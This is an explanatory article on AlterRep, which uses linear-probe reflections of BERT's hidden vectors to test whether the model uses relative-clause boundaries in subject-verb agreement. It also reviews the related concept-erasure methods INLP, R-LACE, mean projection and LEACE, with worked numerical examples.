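# Reflecting Hidden Representations Across Linear Probe Subspaces to Generate Counterfactuals

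## Linear probes, interventions and English verb agreement

A language model turns text into lists of numbers before it predicts a word. Researchers can often recover grammatical facts from those lists with a linear probe, a very simple classifier. For instance, a probe might use the numbers for a noun to classify it as singular or plural with few errors. This shows that the information is present, but not whether the model uses it to predict words. *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues, 2021) introduced AlterRep, a method for testing whether it does. Researchers alter the numbers so that probes detect a chosen value of a concept, let the model finish its computation from the altered numbers, and measure which words become more or less probable. The paper tested whether BERT, a language model that Google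 published in 2018, uses the boundaries of relative clauses to choose between "is" and "are".

### Hidden vectors and the masked word

BERT works on tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary of 30,000. Each token starts with a vector, an ordered list of numbers, which the model then revises in a series of layers. In each layer, self-attention mixes information from the other tokens into each token's vector, so the vector for "bank" differs depending on whether "river" or "loan" is beside it. A hidden vector is the vector for one token at one layer. BERT-base, the smaller of the two models that Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) presented in *BERT*, has 12 layers and 768 numbers per vector, so a ten-token input produces 120 hidden vectors.

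A number in such a list rarely means much on its own because networks spread one feature over many units and reuse one unit for several features, as Davies and Khakzar (2024) note in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*. It is more useful to treat the hidden vector as a point in a 768-dimensional space and look for meaningful directions in that space.

To train BERT, Devlin and colleagues picked 15% of the tokens at random, replaced most of these with the placeholder [MASK], and adjusted the model to predict the original tokens from the remaining text. To predict a masked token, BERT uses the last layer's hidden vector at the [MASK] position to compute a score for each vocabulary entry, then converts the scores into probabilities. BERT can use the words on both sides of the mask, whereas GPT-type models use only the words to the left of the token they predict.

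For example, an experimenter can stop the model's computation after layer 6, replace the hidden vector at [MASK] with another one, and then run layers 7 to 12 unchanged. Any change in the output probabilities is due to the replacement.

### Probes and projections

To build a linear probe, a researcher passes labelled sentences through the model, collects the hidden vectors at one layer, and fits a weight vector w and an intercept b. For a hidden vector h, the probe multiplies each number in h by the matching number in w, adds up the products, and adds b, which gives the score w · h + b. A positive score indicates one value of the concept, and a negative score the other. The points where the score is zero form a flat boundary, which is a line in two dimensions, a plane in three and a hyperplane in 768, though it is usually called a "separating plane" in any number of dimensions. The weight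 vector is perpendicular to this boundary, so it points in the direction in which the score rises fastest.

Orthogonal projection splits a hidden vector h into a part along w and a part at right angles to w. The part along w is ((w · h) / (w · w)) w. For example, in two dimensions with w = (0.6, 0.8), b = 0 and h = (2, 1), the score is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. Since w has length 1, the projection of h onto w is 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6). Subtracting it from h leaves (0.8, −0.6), which is at right angles to w because 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0. Only the part along w affects the probe's output.

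This split allows two operations. The first removes the concept, at least as far as this one probe can detect, by discarding the part along w and keeping (0.8, −0.6). Every hidden vector then gets the same score, b, so the probe can no longer separate the two classes. The second resets the concept by keeping (0.8, −0.6) and replacing the part along w with one of the opposite sign. Adding −1 × w gives (0.2, −1.4), whose score is −1, so the probe now predicts the other value of the concept.

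Researchers use linear probes, even though a network's layers are non-linear, partly because a flexible enough probe can memorise its training labels whatever the model encodes. Its accuracy may then reflect the probe more than the model. Davies and Khakzar review this argument. Linear probes require the assumption that the model encodes the concept along a limited set of directions, which is called the linear subspace hypothesis.

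### What an accurate probe leaves open

A probe may succeed for reasons unrelated to how the model works. It can detect something that is only correlated with the concept. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, gives the example of word frequency, which is correlated with part of speech. A probe can also detect the concept itself in information that no later layer uses.

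Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, constructed a case in which a model had no use for the property in question. They trained sentence encoders to judge whether one sentence follows from another, but kept only training pairs whose main verbs were all in the past tense, so tense could not help with any decision. A probe that they afterwards trained to tell past from present still reached about 83% with one of these encoders, where guessing gives 50%. An encoder that had trained on an equally large ordinary sample gave practically the same figure. Much of the tense information seems to have come in with the ready-made word vectors from which the encoders started: in a comparison with randomly initialised word vectors, accuracy fell from 82% to 61%. (The probe here was a small neural network and not a linear one, but Ravichander and colleagues kept the target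 words in the training and test data separate, which rules out simple memorisation of words.)

The gap persists in much larger models. In *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, Shafran and Geva (2026) measured how strongly the outputs of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters respond to small movements of a hidden vector in different directions. Nearly all the sensitivity was in a few dozen directions, around 1% of the dimensions, and those directions changed with the context. Across 50 concepts, movement along a linear probe's direction had only 37.6% more capacity to change the output than movement along a random one. So a direction can separate two classes of hidden vectors very well while the rest of the network barely responds to movement along it.

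Even a probe direction that does affect behaviour can mix information the model uses with information it doesn't. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis et al., 2026) breaks down one such direction, a probe for truth in Gemma-2-9B, into finer features. Of the 100 features that the probe weighted most, only 12 were also among the 100 to which the model's True/False answer was most sensitive. Deleting shared features flipped the answer on 13 to 27% of statements, depending on how many were deleted. Deleting features that only the probe weighted heavily flipped about 6%, and deleting random features flipped 1%.

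A model could encode a concept non-linearly and still use it, and a linear probe would miss it. *Interpretable Cross-Lingual Alignment in Small Language Models* (2026) includes the common rule of thumb that decodability is necessary but not sufficient for a causal role. The claim that it is necessary is too strong when the probe is linear.

### Amnesic probing

If a model uses some information, removing that information should make its predictions worse. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) tests this by removing a grammatical property from BERT's hidden vectors and measuring how well the model still predicts words. Projecting out one probe's direction is seldom enough, because a new probe can usually detect the property along another direction. The paper therefore uses iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which trains a probe, projects out its direction, and repeats.

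Any damage to a hidden vector might make predictions worse, so Elazar and colleagues also removed an equal number of random directions for comparison. A probe could identify a word's part of speech, out of 12 classes, with 92% accuracy. Removing that property cut word prediction accuracy from 94% to 62%, while the random removal left it at 90%. A probe could also tell whether a word begins a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always giving the more common answer. Removing this property did not reduce word prediction accuracy, which went from 94.0% to 94.2%. Across all six properties studied, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the effect of removal.

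Those figures come from a setting where the input included the word to be predicted, which is why the baseline is so high. With the word masked, the baseline was about 57%, and removing information about phrase beginnings lowered accuracy by 0.8 points, compared with about 0.3 for the random control. So "not used at all" would overstate the finding for masked words, but the effect is still far smaller than that of removing part of speech, which lowered accuracy to 33%.

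Random removal, the control, can also do more damage than targeted removal. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated three of the experiments and found this for two of the properties when they used INLP. Both properties have over 40 classes, and INLP needed more than 750 projections for each, which leaves little of a 768-dimensional vector intact. With two gentler methods, which needed only one projection per class, targeted removal did more damage than random removal. These results still support the conclusion that BERT uses these properties, but the original evidence for it was weaker than it seemed.

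Removal has another limit that better tools do not fix, because it only measures how much performance drops. If BERT predicts words less well without some piece of syntactic information, that information probably mattered, but the drop does not show whether BERT was using it as English grammar requires. To test that, an experimenter needs a concept whose two values require different words.

### Agreement across a relative clause

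A present-tense English verb agrees with its subject in number, and the subject need not be the nearest noun. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" (Millière 2024, *Language Models as Models of Language*), the verb agrees with the plural "keys", even though the singular "cabinet" comes right before it. A noun like "cabinet", which differs in number from the subject and may lead to the wrong verb form, is called an attractor.

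Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, made attractors a standard test for language models. They fed sentences from Wikipedia word by word into an LSTM, an older type of network, and compared the probabilities it gave to the singular and plural forms of the verb. With several attractors before the verb, a model trained only to predict the next word scored below the 50% expected by chance, so the attractors must have biased it towards the verb form that agreed with them. BERT handles such sentences almost perfectly, according to later work that Millière reviews.

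A relative clause is a clause that modifies a noun, such as "that my cousin likes" in "the books that my cousin likes". English often lets the speaker drop "that", and then no separate word marks where the clause begins. Ravfogel and colleagues use this sentence:

> The skater the officers love [MASK] happy.

In "The skater the officers love [MASK] happy", the relative clause "the officers love" ends before the gap, so the missing verb belongs to the main clause and should be "is", to agree with "the skater". A reader who took the missing verb to be inside the relative clause would connect it with "the officers" and predict "are". The plural attractor "officers" is essential because in "The skater the officer loves [MASK] happy" both readings lead to "is", and we can't tell from the verb where the reader placed the boundary.

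BERT could prefer "is" in the first sentence without using the boundary, because the crude rule "agree with the first noun" gives the same result. That rule fails on "The bankers knew the officer [MASK] nice", but BERT could get any set of test sentences right through some other shortcut. Probes can tell words inside relative clauses from words outside them at every layer of BERT, but this doesn't show that BERT uses the boundary either. Ravfogel and colleagues found that only changes in the middle layers shifted BERT's choice of verb as grammar predicts.

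Resetting the concept gives a stronger test than either. The experimenter produces two altered versions of the hidden vector at [MASK]. The positive counterfactual encodes that the position is inside the relative clause, which is false, and the negative counterfactual encodes that it is outside, which is true. If BERT uses clause boundaries to choose the verb, as English grammar requires, the positive counterfactual should raise the probability of "are" and the negative one should raise that of "is". Arbitrary damage to the vector could make BERT's predictions worse, but it is much less likely to favor "are" in the first case and "is" in the second.

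Ravfogel and colleagues treat positive findings as evidence that the model uses the encoded information. They are more cautious about negative findings because the later layers are non-linear and may transform the altered vector in ways that a linear method cannot capture.

### What "counterfactual" means here

Ravfogel and colleagues take the term "counterfactual" from research on counterfactual examples, where it means a version of something altered in only one respect. The altered hidden vector should differ from the original only in whether it represents the word as inside a relative clause. The information about neighbouring words and subject number should stay the same. They describe their procedure as an approximation to this. It keeps the part of the vector at right angles to the probe directions exactly fixed, but if those directions also carry other information, that will change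 too.

Philosophers and statisticians often use "counterfactual" in a more demanding sense. In the computer scientist Judea Pearl's framework, a counterfactual concerns what would have happened in one particular case had one thing been different, with every background factor, including chance, held as it actually was. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues, 2026) points out that experiments of this kind replace one hidden vector with another, which makes them interventional queries in Pearl's terms. Chance matters little in practice for BERT, because the model always gives the same output for the same input when its random training features are switched off. A more serious problem is that BERT's earlier layers may not produce the altered vector for any English sentence. In that case, the experiment shows how the later layers respond to the vector,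 but not what BERT would have predicted for any real sentence.

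## Finding the subspace that encodes a concept

AlterRep changes a hidden vector only within the concept subspace, so the choice of subspace determines what the experiment tests. If the subspace omits some directions that encode the concept, the altered vector still partly encodes the old value. The rank of a subspace, m, is the number of independent directions in it. Ravfogel and colleagues used a rank of 8 for relative clauses in BERT.

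### Iterative nullspace projection

AlterRep gets its directions from INLP, which Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced as a way to remove information such as gender from word vectors. For a concept with two values, the steps are:

1. Train a linear probe on labelled hidden vectors.
2. Divide the probe's weight vector by its length, which gives a direction w₁ of length 1.
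3. Project w₁ out of each hidden vector h, which leaves h − (w₁ · h) w₁. The results lie in the probe's nullspace, the set of all vectors at right angles to w₁.
4. Train a new probe on the projected vectors with the same labels, which gives w₂, and project again.
5. Stop after m rounds.

To remove the concept, an experimenter keeps the projected vectors and usually continues until no new probe does better than always guessing the more common label. AlterRep needs the probe directions because they span the concept subspace.

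Each new direction is at right angles to all the earlier ones. If gradient training starts from a weight vector of zeros, it repeatedly adds multiples of the training vectors, so the finished weight vector is a weighted sum of them. The first projection puts every training vector at right angles to w₁, so the next weight vector is at right angles to w₁ too. For example, with w₁ = (0.6, 0.8, 0), the vectors (2, 1, 3) and (−1, 2, 1) become (0.8, −0.6, 3) and (−1.6, 1.2, 1). Both have a dot product of zero with w₁, and so does any weighted sum of them.

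This proof requires a convex loss function and weights that start at zero. A penalty on the length of the weight vector has the same effect, because any component orthogonal to all the data would add length without changing any score. The support vector machines that AlterRep uses as probes have such a penalty. AlterRep needs the probe directions to be orthogonal so that it can change a vector's coordinate along one direction without affecting the other probes' scores.

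Each round also leaves less information for the next probe to use. In BERT, the first probe for relative clauses was over 90% accurate at every layer after the input embeddings, but accuracy falls in later rounds. In the INLP paper's test on short biographies, Ravfogel and colleagues listed the words closest to either end of the first 15 gender directions. The first direction separated "he" and "his" from "she" and "her". The fifth had years such as 1935 and 1955 at the male end and "yoga" at the female end, and the eighth had "Papers" and "Categories" at the male end. It was unclear whether these later directions were noise or reflected real differences in how people write about men and women.

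Weak probes are a particular problem for reflection because it depends on the sign of each coordinate. If a probe is 95% accurate, nearly all vectors of the positive class are on its positive side, and moving a vector to that side makes it more like that class. With a probe that is 53% accurate on balanced classes, almost half the vectors are on the wrong side, so the sign is a poor indicator of class. AlterRep sets the sign along both probes' directions in the same way.

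### How many directions to keep

INLP may miss directions that help to encode the concept if m is small, and it includes directions that have little to do with the concept if m is large. Ravfogel and colleagues point out that 768 rounds on BERT-base would return the entire space, which is useless for isolating a concept. Their relative-clause results changed little over a range of values of m, but another concept or model may need a different value.

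Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues (2023), in *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions*, show what can happen when INLP removes too little. They used models that judge whether one sentence follows from another, and test sentences in which the right answer depends on exactly two features. One is the relation between two swapped nouns, such as "dog" and "animal", and the other is whether the context, for instance a negation, reverses the direction of the inference. Removing both features together left one model's accuracy at about 80%. They then removed the answer itself. A probe's accuracy at reading the answer from the hidden vectors fell from 78% to about 41%, yet the model's accuracy fell by only 1.6 points. (A second model, with different fine-tuning, lost 16.5 points.)

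A model needs the answer it is about to give, so the removal must have left enough information for the model to produce it. Rozanova and colleagues attribute this to how few directions INLP removes, relative to the size of the hidden vectors, when a concept has only two or three values. Removing the same number of random directions, the usual control, also had no effect, so the comparison was uninformative.

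When INLP runs for too long, its later rounds can do roughly what random projections do. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) found this in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, which repeated the experiments on gender in word vectors. Puzzlingly, 35 rounds of INLP made the similarities between word vectors agree better with human judgements. The correlation rose from 0.373 to 0.489, mainly between rounds 8 and 14, when linear probes could barely detect gender any more. When they ran only 8 rounds and then removed 27 random directions, the correlation averaged 0.486 over 500 runs.

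### R-LACE

INLP needs many rounds partly because the best direction for reading a concept can be a poor direction for removing it. Suppose each vector has two numbers, y + n and n, where y is the concept (+1 or −1) and n is unrelated noise. Subtracting the second number from the first gives y exactly, so a good probe finds the direction (1, −1). Projecting out that direction replaces both numbers with their average, y/2 + n, so a second probe can still partly read y. Removing the direction (1, 0) instead leaves only n, so one round is enough.

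Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, look for such directions by setting up a game between two players. One player adjusts the weights θ of a linear probe to make its prediction errors small. The other chooses a matrix P that projects out m directions, and tries to make the same errors large. For hidden vectors x and labels y, the game is

min over θ, max over P, of the sum of loss(y, θ · Px).

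This is called a minimax game. The experimenter fixes m in advance, and the paper recommends the smallest m that makes the probe fail as badly as possible.

If the probe is a linear regression, the game has an exact solution, which is to remove the direction Xᵀy, the covariance of the (centred) hidden vectors with the label. INLP first removes (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy, the weights of the best regression. In the made-up example, the two directions are (1, 0) and (1, −1), respectively. So INLP can remove more directions than necessary even in a very simple case.

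No formula is known for finding the subspace when the probe is a classifier, and a direct search is difficult because projection matrices do not form a convex set. The average of two projection matrices is usually not a projection, since it shrinks some directions by half where a projection would keep or delete them. R-LACE (relaxed linear adversarial concept erasure) therefore includes these averages by searching over all symmetric matrices whose eigenvalues, the factors by which they stretch their main directions, lie between 0 and 1 and have a fixed sum. The algorithm alternates between a small step that improves the probe and a small step that changes P to make the probe worse. After each change to P, it moves P to the nearest allowed matrix. In the word-vector experiment, the final matrix was close to a projection.

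R-LACE needed far fewer directions than INLP to remove gender. On word vectors, removing one direction with R-LACE lowered a linear probe's accuracy at predicting gender from 100% to almost 50%, while INLP had not reached chance after removing 20. The next table gives the accuracy of predicting gender and profession from biographies encoded by BERT. The experimenters wanted to remove gender while preserving profession. Always guessing the more common gender gives 53.5% accuracy.

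| Method | Rank removed | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 99.3% | 79.1% |
| INLP | 1 | 99.0% | 79.1% |
| INLP | 100 | 53.2% | 71.9% |
| R-LACE | 1 | 52.5% | 78.9% |

The INLP paper concluded that dozens or even hundreds of directions encode gender. This is compatible with R-LACE's single direction, because a probe can predict a concept from many different directions even if removing one well-chosen direction makes all linear probes fail. R-LACE prevents only linear probes from recovering gender, and non-linear classifiers could still recover it from the word vectors with over 90% accuracy.

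INLP and R-LACE are closely related. A newer method in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) keeps INLP's loop of fitting a probe and editing the vectors, but replaces the full projection with a gradient update. Under suitable restrictions, its objective is the same as R-LACE's.

R-LACE has a practical drawback for AlterRep, though, because it returns a projection matrix instead of a set of probes. Each INLP probe has a positive side, where it predicts that the concept is present. A projection matrix doesn't identify a positive side, since projecting out w is the same operation as projecting out −w. At rank 1, this is easy to fix by checking which side most of the positive examples lie on.

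At higher ranks, the axes within the subspace are arbitrary too, and the choice affects the result. For example, suppose a vector has coordinates (3, −1) in a two-dimensional subspace, and both axes point towards the positive class. Making both coordinates negative gives (−3, −1). If the axes are instead (1, 1) and (1, −1), again both treated as positive, making both new coordinates negative and converting back to the original axes gives (−3, 1). Removal would give the same result with either pair of axes.

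### Training examples and correlated concepts

All of these methods identify the concept only through the labels, so anything that distinguishes the positive examples from the negative ones can become part of the subspace. For this reason, Ravfogel and colleagues put all the verbs in their relative-clause training sentences into the past tense, where most English verbs have the same form for singular and plural subjects. They also made sure the same words appeared as positive examples in some sentences and as negative examples in others.

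The INLP paper's experiment on biographies controls for a correlated concept in another way. A larger share of nurses than surgeons are women, so a gender probe can partly rely on profession. The paper therefore trained each round's probe on people from a single, randomly chosen profession. This also addresses a related problem: after removal, probes may fail to read gender across the whole dataset but still succeed among nurses alone. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) treats removal within each such group as a separate requirement from removal overall.

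*Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves that a probe can use correlated features even when the concept's own features are enough for perfect accuracy. The proof considers probes that maximise the margin, the distance between the boundary and the nearest training points, as support vector machines do. Only the nearest points determine such a boundary. If another feature happens to separate those few points in the same way as the concept does, the probe can widen its margin by using that feature as well.

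In a small example, each vector has a concept feature followed by an unrelated feature. The positive examples are (1, 0.5) and (3, −0.5), and the negative ones are (−1, −0.5) and (−3, 0.5). The concept feature alone classifies all four correctly, with a margin of 1. The unrelated feature doesn't predict the label across the four examples, since its sign matches the concept feature's in two of them and is opposite in the other two. But the signs match in the two points nearest the boundary, so tilting the probe to the direction (1, 0.5) increases the margin to about 1.12. Training therefore tilts the probe, even though the tilt doesn't improve accuracy.

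Projecting out a tilted direction removes part of the unrelated feature and mixes the rest with the concept. Kumar and colleagues prove that later rounds of INLP cannot undo this, and that enough rounds can destroy all the information in the vectors. They assume in their proofs that the concept and the other features start out in separate coordinates, which is more favorable than the arrangement in a real model is likely to be.

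They also ran experiments without these assumptions. They first trained classifiers only on examples with one value of a concept, so the classifiers had no reason to use it. One classifier judged whether two sentences contradict each other, and the concept was the presence of negation words such as "never". Removing a concept that a classifier doesn't use shouldn't change its accuracy. But when negation was correlated with contradiction in the data for INLP, the classifier's accuracy eventually fell to chance. The accuracy of two tweet classifiers fell below 60%, where guessing gives 50%. In an artificial dataset, accuracy fell to chance at every level of correlation, and faster when the correlation was stronger.

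Stopping INLP early did not solve the problem. In the artificial dataset, the task was to detect number words, and the unwanted concept was sentence length. In one setting, the two labels agreed in 80% of examples. At the round where accuracy first dropped, changing a sentence's length shifted the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before INLP began. In amnesic probing, the drop in accuracy would have counted as evidence that the original classifier used length.

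Balancing the training data helps, since the negation classifier did not fall to chance when the two labels were uncorrelated. But the artificial dataset and the four-point example show that balancing is not always enough.

### Mean projection and LEACE

A support vector machine depends mostly on the points near the boundary, so it can choose a direction that fits the rest of the data poorly. Mean projection, which Haghighatkhah and colleagues proposed as a replacement for INLP, uses all the points. It averages the hidden vectors of each class and projects out the difference between the two averages, so that both classes have the same mean. In the example with y and n, the averages are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so the method finds the right direction immediately.

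On word vectors, one mean projection reduced a linear gender probe's accuracy to 50.6%, while INLP took 14 rounds to reach the same level. Mean projection also did less damage elsewhere, changing 8 of the 120 nearest neighbours of 40 random words, compared with 43 for INLP. But a few extreme vectors can pull an average away from most of the data, which also shifts the direction.

*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) develops least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), which reduces the covariance between the hidden vectors and the concept to zero with the smallest possible average change to the vectors. When this covariance is zero, no linear probe can achieve a lower expected loss than one that ignores the vectors. LEACE subtracts the mean, rescales the space so that all directions have equal variance and are uncorrelated, removes the part that varies with the concept, and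 then reverses the rescaling. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* notes that for a two-valued concept, this removes at most one direction in the rescaled space.

In the original space, LEACE is usually an oblique projection, meaning that it does not move vectors at right angles to the subspace where they end up. In the example with y and n, LEACE effectively uses the direction (1, −1) to work out y, then subtracts y from the first number only, so each vector (y + n, n) becomes (n, n). Mean projection would give (0, n), which also removes y but is further from the original on average.

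Dobrzeniecka and colleagues repeated the amnesic probing experiments with two gentler methods, mean projection and LEACE. After removing information about the grammatical relations between words, they measured how closely the vectors still pointed in their original directions, with 1 meaning no change. The average was 0.31 for INLP, 0.83 for mean projection and 0.92 for LEACE. They also gave the correct grammatical labels back to the model after removal. If only grammatical information had been lost, this should have restored its word predictions. Accuracy returned to about 97% with mean projection or LEACE but only 87% with INLP, so INLP must have removed other useful information.

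INLP's results also varied between experiments. The number of rounds it needs depends partly on random starting values, and the strength of the random control depends on the number of rounds. For detailed part-of-speech tags, word-prediction accuracy after removing random directions was 56% in the original amnesic probing study and 5% in the replication.

The replication's figures come from single runs, though Dobrzeniecka and colleagues report that other runs they checked gave similar results. The most extreme figures are for the two properties with the most classes. The gap was much smaller for the 12 basic parts of speech, where INLP removed 240 directions and averaged 0.80, compared with about 0.9 for the other two methods. An AlterRep experiment on a two-valued concept with m = 8 is even further from those extremes.

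### From removal to reflection

Nearly all of this evidence comes from removing concepts. Leakage carries over most directly to reflection, because AlterRep uses INLP's own probes. If a relative-clause probe also responded to subject number, reflection could change the number along with the clause boundary. BERT might then switch from "is" to "are" without using the boundary, so leakage would be more misleading here than general damage to the vector. Kumar and colleagues suspect that every probe-based method has similar problems, but they did not test reflection.

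In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) compared reflection with removal, using the same INLP probes for both. They deliberately left correlations in the probes' training data. On their measure of how completely the target concept changed, reflection scored 1.00 at BERT's last layer and removal scored 0.33. Reflection preserved another concept, the grammatical number of a distracting noun, slightly less well than removal did (0.72 against 0.78). Reflection therefore avoided removal's main weakness in this test, but it still affected the other concept.

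Reflection does not gradually destroy the vector as removal does, because an exact mirror image has the same length as the original, however many directions the experimenter uses. With a very large m, though, dozens or hundreds of nearly uninformative probes determine the signs of the mirror image's coordinates. Removing a few directions may have no effect on the model, but reflection can work with few directions. Eight were enough to shift BERT's choice of verb.

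The removal experiments cannot show whether R-LACE, mean projection or LEACE would improve reflection. The example with y and n shows why a better direction for removal may be worse for reflection. When y = 1 and n = −0.8, the vector is (0.2, −0.8), and changing only y to −1 would make it (−1.8, −0.8). Reflecting along (1, 0), the direction that mean projection finds, gives (−0.2, −0.8). The first number minus the second is still positive, so the best probe still predicts y = 1. Reflecting along (1, −1), the best probe's direction, gives (−0.8, 0.2). The probe's output is now −1, as intended, but the noise has changed from −0.8 to 0.2.

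LEACE would do better in this case. It removes y by moving the vector to (−0.8, −0.8), and repeating that step gives exactly (−1.8, −0.8). Real hidden vectors are unlikely to give such an exact result, and repeating an oblique step would not produce the mirror image that AlterRep computes.

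## Reflecting a hidden vector across the probe boundaries

AlterRep extends ordinary mirror reflection from one plane to several. Suppose a probe's weight vector w has length 1 and the probe has no intercept, so its boundary passes through the origin. The coordinate w · h is then the distance from h to the boundary, with a plus sign on one side and a minus sign on the other. Subtracting (w · h)w once puts h on the boundary, as removal does. Subtracting it twice takes h equally far to the other side:

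h − 2(w · h)w

For example, let the hidden vector be h = (3, −1, 2), and let INLP's two probe directions be w₁ = (1, 0, 0) and w₂ = (0, 1, 0). The coordinates of h on these directions are 3 and −1, and neither probe uses the third number. Reflecting h along w₁ gives (−3, −1, 2).

The same operation is multiplication by the Householder matrix I − 2wwᵀ, where I is the identity matrix. It reverses w and leaves every vector perpendicular to w unchanged. *Geometric and Dynamic Scaling in Deep Transformers* (2026) proves in an appendix that the matrix is its own inverse, preserves lengths, and has determinant −1, so it reverses handedness as a mirror does.

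For any two vectors of equal length, some reflection turns one into the other. *Householder Pseudo-Rotation* (Pham and Nguyen, 2024), a paper on editing language models, cites this result from 1958. Where a reflected vector ends up therefore depends on the choice of plane. An experimenter who already knew the right counterfactual vector could work out the plane from it, but in AlterRep that vector is unknown, so the planes have to come from probes.

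### Learned mirrors for word vectors

A year before AlterRep, Ishibashi, Sudoh and colleagues (2020), in *Reflection-based Word Attribute Transfer*, used reflection to change one attribute of a word vector, such as gender. The standard method subtracted "man − woman" from "king" to get a vector near "queen". Going from "queen" to "king" requires adding the difference instead, and "person" should not move at all, so the user has to know each word's gender in advance. Reflection removes this requirement because it moves vectors on either side of the mirror to the other side and leaves vectors on the mirror where they are.

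Their mirror can pass through any point p, so it need not contain the origin. With a as the direction at right angles to the mirror, a word vector v becomes

v − 2 (((v − p) · a) / (a · a)) a

Small neural networks compute a and p. During training, Ishibashi and colleagues penalised the distance between each reflected word and its known partner. They also penalised any movement of words without the attribute.

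Using one mirror per attribute worked badly. With word2vec vectors, reflection placed 20.8% of the gendered test words closest to their partner, and none of the words in the singular–plural test. Adding or subtracting a difference vector got 62.5% of the gendered words right when the word's gender was known. A single mirror has to pass through the midpoint of every pair, but real pairs aren't arranged that regularly. For instance, "actress" is always feminine, but "actor" is often neutral.

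Ishibashi and colleagues therefore let the mirror depend on the word as well as the attribute. Accuracy rose to 41.7% for gender and 22% for number. With another set of word vectors, GloVe, it was 45.8% for gender and 50% for number. The gender test had only 12 pairs. However, a second reflection may not restore the original word, because the reflected word has its own mirror.

Over 99% of the words without the attribute stayed in place under either version. This test is lenient, because a word counts as moved only if its reflected vector is closest to a different word in the vocabulary. On antonyms, the single mirror left 100% of the unrelated words in place and transferred 0% of the antonyms correctly, the same scores a mirror would get if it barely moved anything.

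The main difference from AlterRep is that Ishibashi and colleagues trained their mirrors on pairs, which show where each vector should end up. AlterRep's probes learn only from labels, inside or outside a relative clause, so their training favours planes that separate the two classes, whether or not reflecting a vector across them produces a realistic counterpart.

### AlterRep's two formulas

INLP supplies m probe directions w₁, …, wₘ at right angles to each other, which we can take to have length 1. Write cⱼ for the coordinate wⱼ · h, and h₀ for the part of h in the nullspace. Then

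h = h₀ + c₁w₁ + … + cₘwₘ

In the example, h₀ = (0, 0, 2), c₁ = 3 and c₂ = −1. Ravfogel and colleagues define the negative and positive counterfactuals as

h⁻ = h₀ + α Σⱼ (−1)^SIGN(cⱼ) cⱼwⱼ

h⁺ = h₀ + α Σⱼ (−1)^(1 − SIGN(cⱼ)) cⱼwⱼ

where α is a positive number and SIGN(x) is 1 if x is at least zero and 0 otherwise. The exponent decides whether a coordinate keeps its sign. For the negative counterfactual, SIGN(3) = 1, so the formula multiplies the first coordinate by −1 and gets −3. SIGN(−1) = 0, so the second coordinate stays at −1. With α = 1 the result is (−3, −1, 2). For the positive counterfactual the exponents are the other way round, so 3 stays as it is, −1 becomes 1, and the result is (3, 1, 2).

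The exponents make the formulas look more complicated than they are. A coordinate whose sign we force to be positive is just its absolute value, so

h⁻ = h₀ − α Σⱼ |cⱼ|wⱼ and h⁺ = h₀ + α Σⱼ |cⱼ|wⱼ

The two counterfactuals lie at equal distances on either side of h₀, the vector that removal would leave. Here, h₀ = (0, 0, 2) is the midpoint of (−3, −1, 2) and (3, 1, 2).

At α = 1, one of the counterfactuals may therefore be the original vector. If h were (−3, −1, 2), for example, the negative counterfactual would equal h. It would move h further from the boundary, as Ravfogel and colleagues describe, only if α were greater than 1. This matters for relative clauses because the masked verb is outside the clause and BERT usually encodes it that way.

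The formulas cover only two-valued concepts because a sign has two values, so Ravfogel and colleagues assume that no relative clause contains another. For nested clauses, they suggest replacing inside/outside with nesting depth and using a variant of the method, but they don't develop this variant.

### Why every probe predicts the chosen class

Ravfogel and colleagues prove that all m probes class h⁻ as negative and h⁺ as positive. To check this for the negative counterfactual, take any probe direction wₖ and compute its score on h⁻:

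wₖ · h⁻ = wₖ · h₀ − α Σⱼ |cⱼ| (wₖ · wⱼ)

The first term is zero because the nullspace is at right angles to every probe direction. In the sum, wₖ · wⱼ is zero unless j = k, because the probe directions are at right angles to each other. Only the j = k term is left, and since wₖ · wₖ = 1, the score is −α|cₖ|, which is negative because α is positive. By the same argument, the positive counterfactual has a score of α|cₖ|.

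INLP trains its second probe on vectors from which it has already removed w₁, but this probe can still classify a counterfactual that has a component along w₁. Because w₂ · w₁ = 0, that component adds nothing to the second probe's score, and the same holds for every later probe.

The proof doesn't cover the case where a coordinate is exactly zero. The score then stays at zero in both counterfactuals, and since SIGN(0) = 1, the prediction is positive in both, so the negative counterfactual fails for that probe. This gap is harmless because a real hidden vector will almost never have a coordinate of exactly zero.

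The requirement that probe directions be at right angles is more serious. Suppose training had gone slightly wrong and the second probe's direction were v = (−0.28, −0.96, 0), which has length 1 but is not at right angles to w₁. Its score on h is −0.84 + 0.96 = 0.12. The formula subtracts 3w₁ and 0.12v from (0, 0, 2), which gives about (−2.97, 0.12, 2). The second probe's score on this "negative" counterfactual is 0.72, so it predicts the positive class more strongly than before, because the large change along w₁ outweighs the small one along v.

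In the INLP paper, Ravfogel and colleagues point out that removal works even when the probe directions are not at right angles, because they compute the final projection from the span of all the directions together. AlterRep uses the directions one by one, so an experimenter who trains probes in an unusual way should check the dot products between the directions before reflecting.

Even when all its conditions hold, the proof covers only the m probes that INLP trained. A new probe or the rest of BERT might treat the counterfactual differently.

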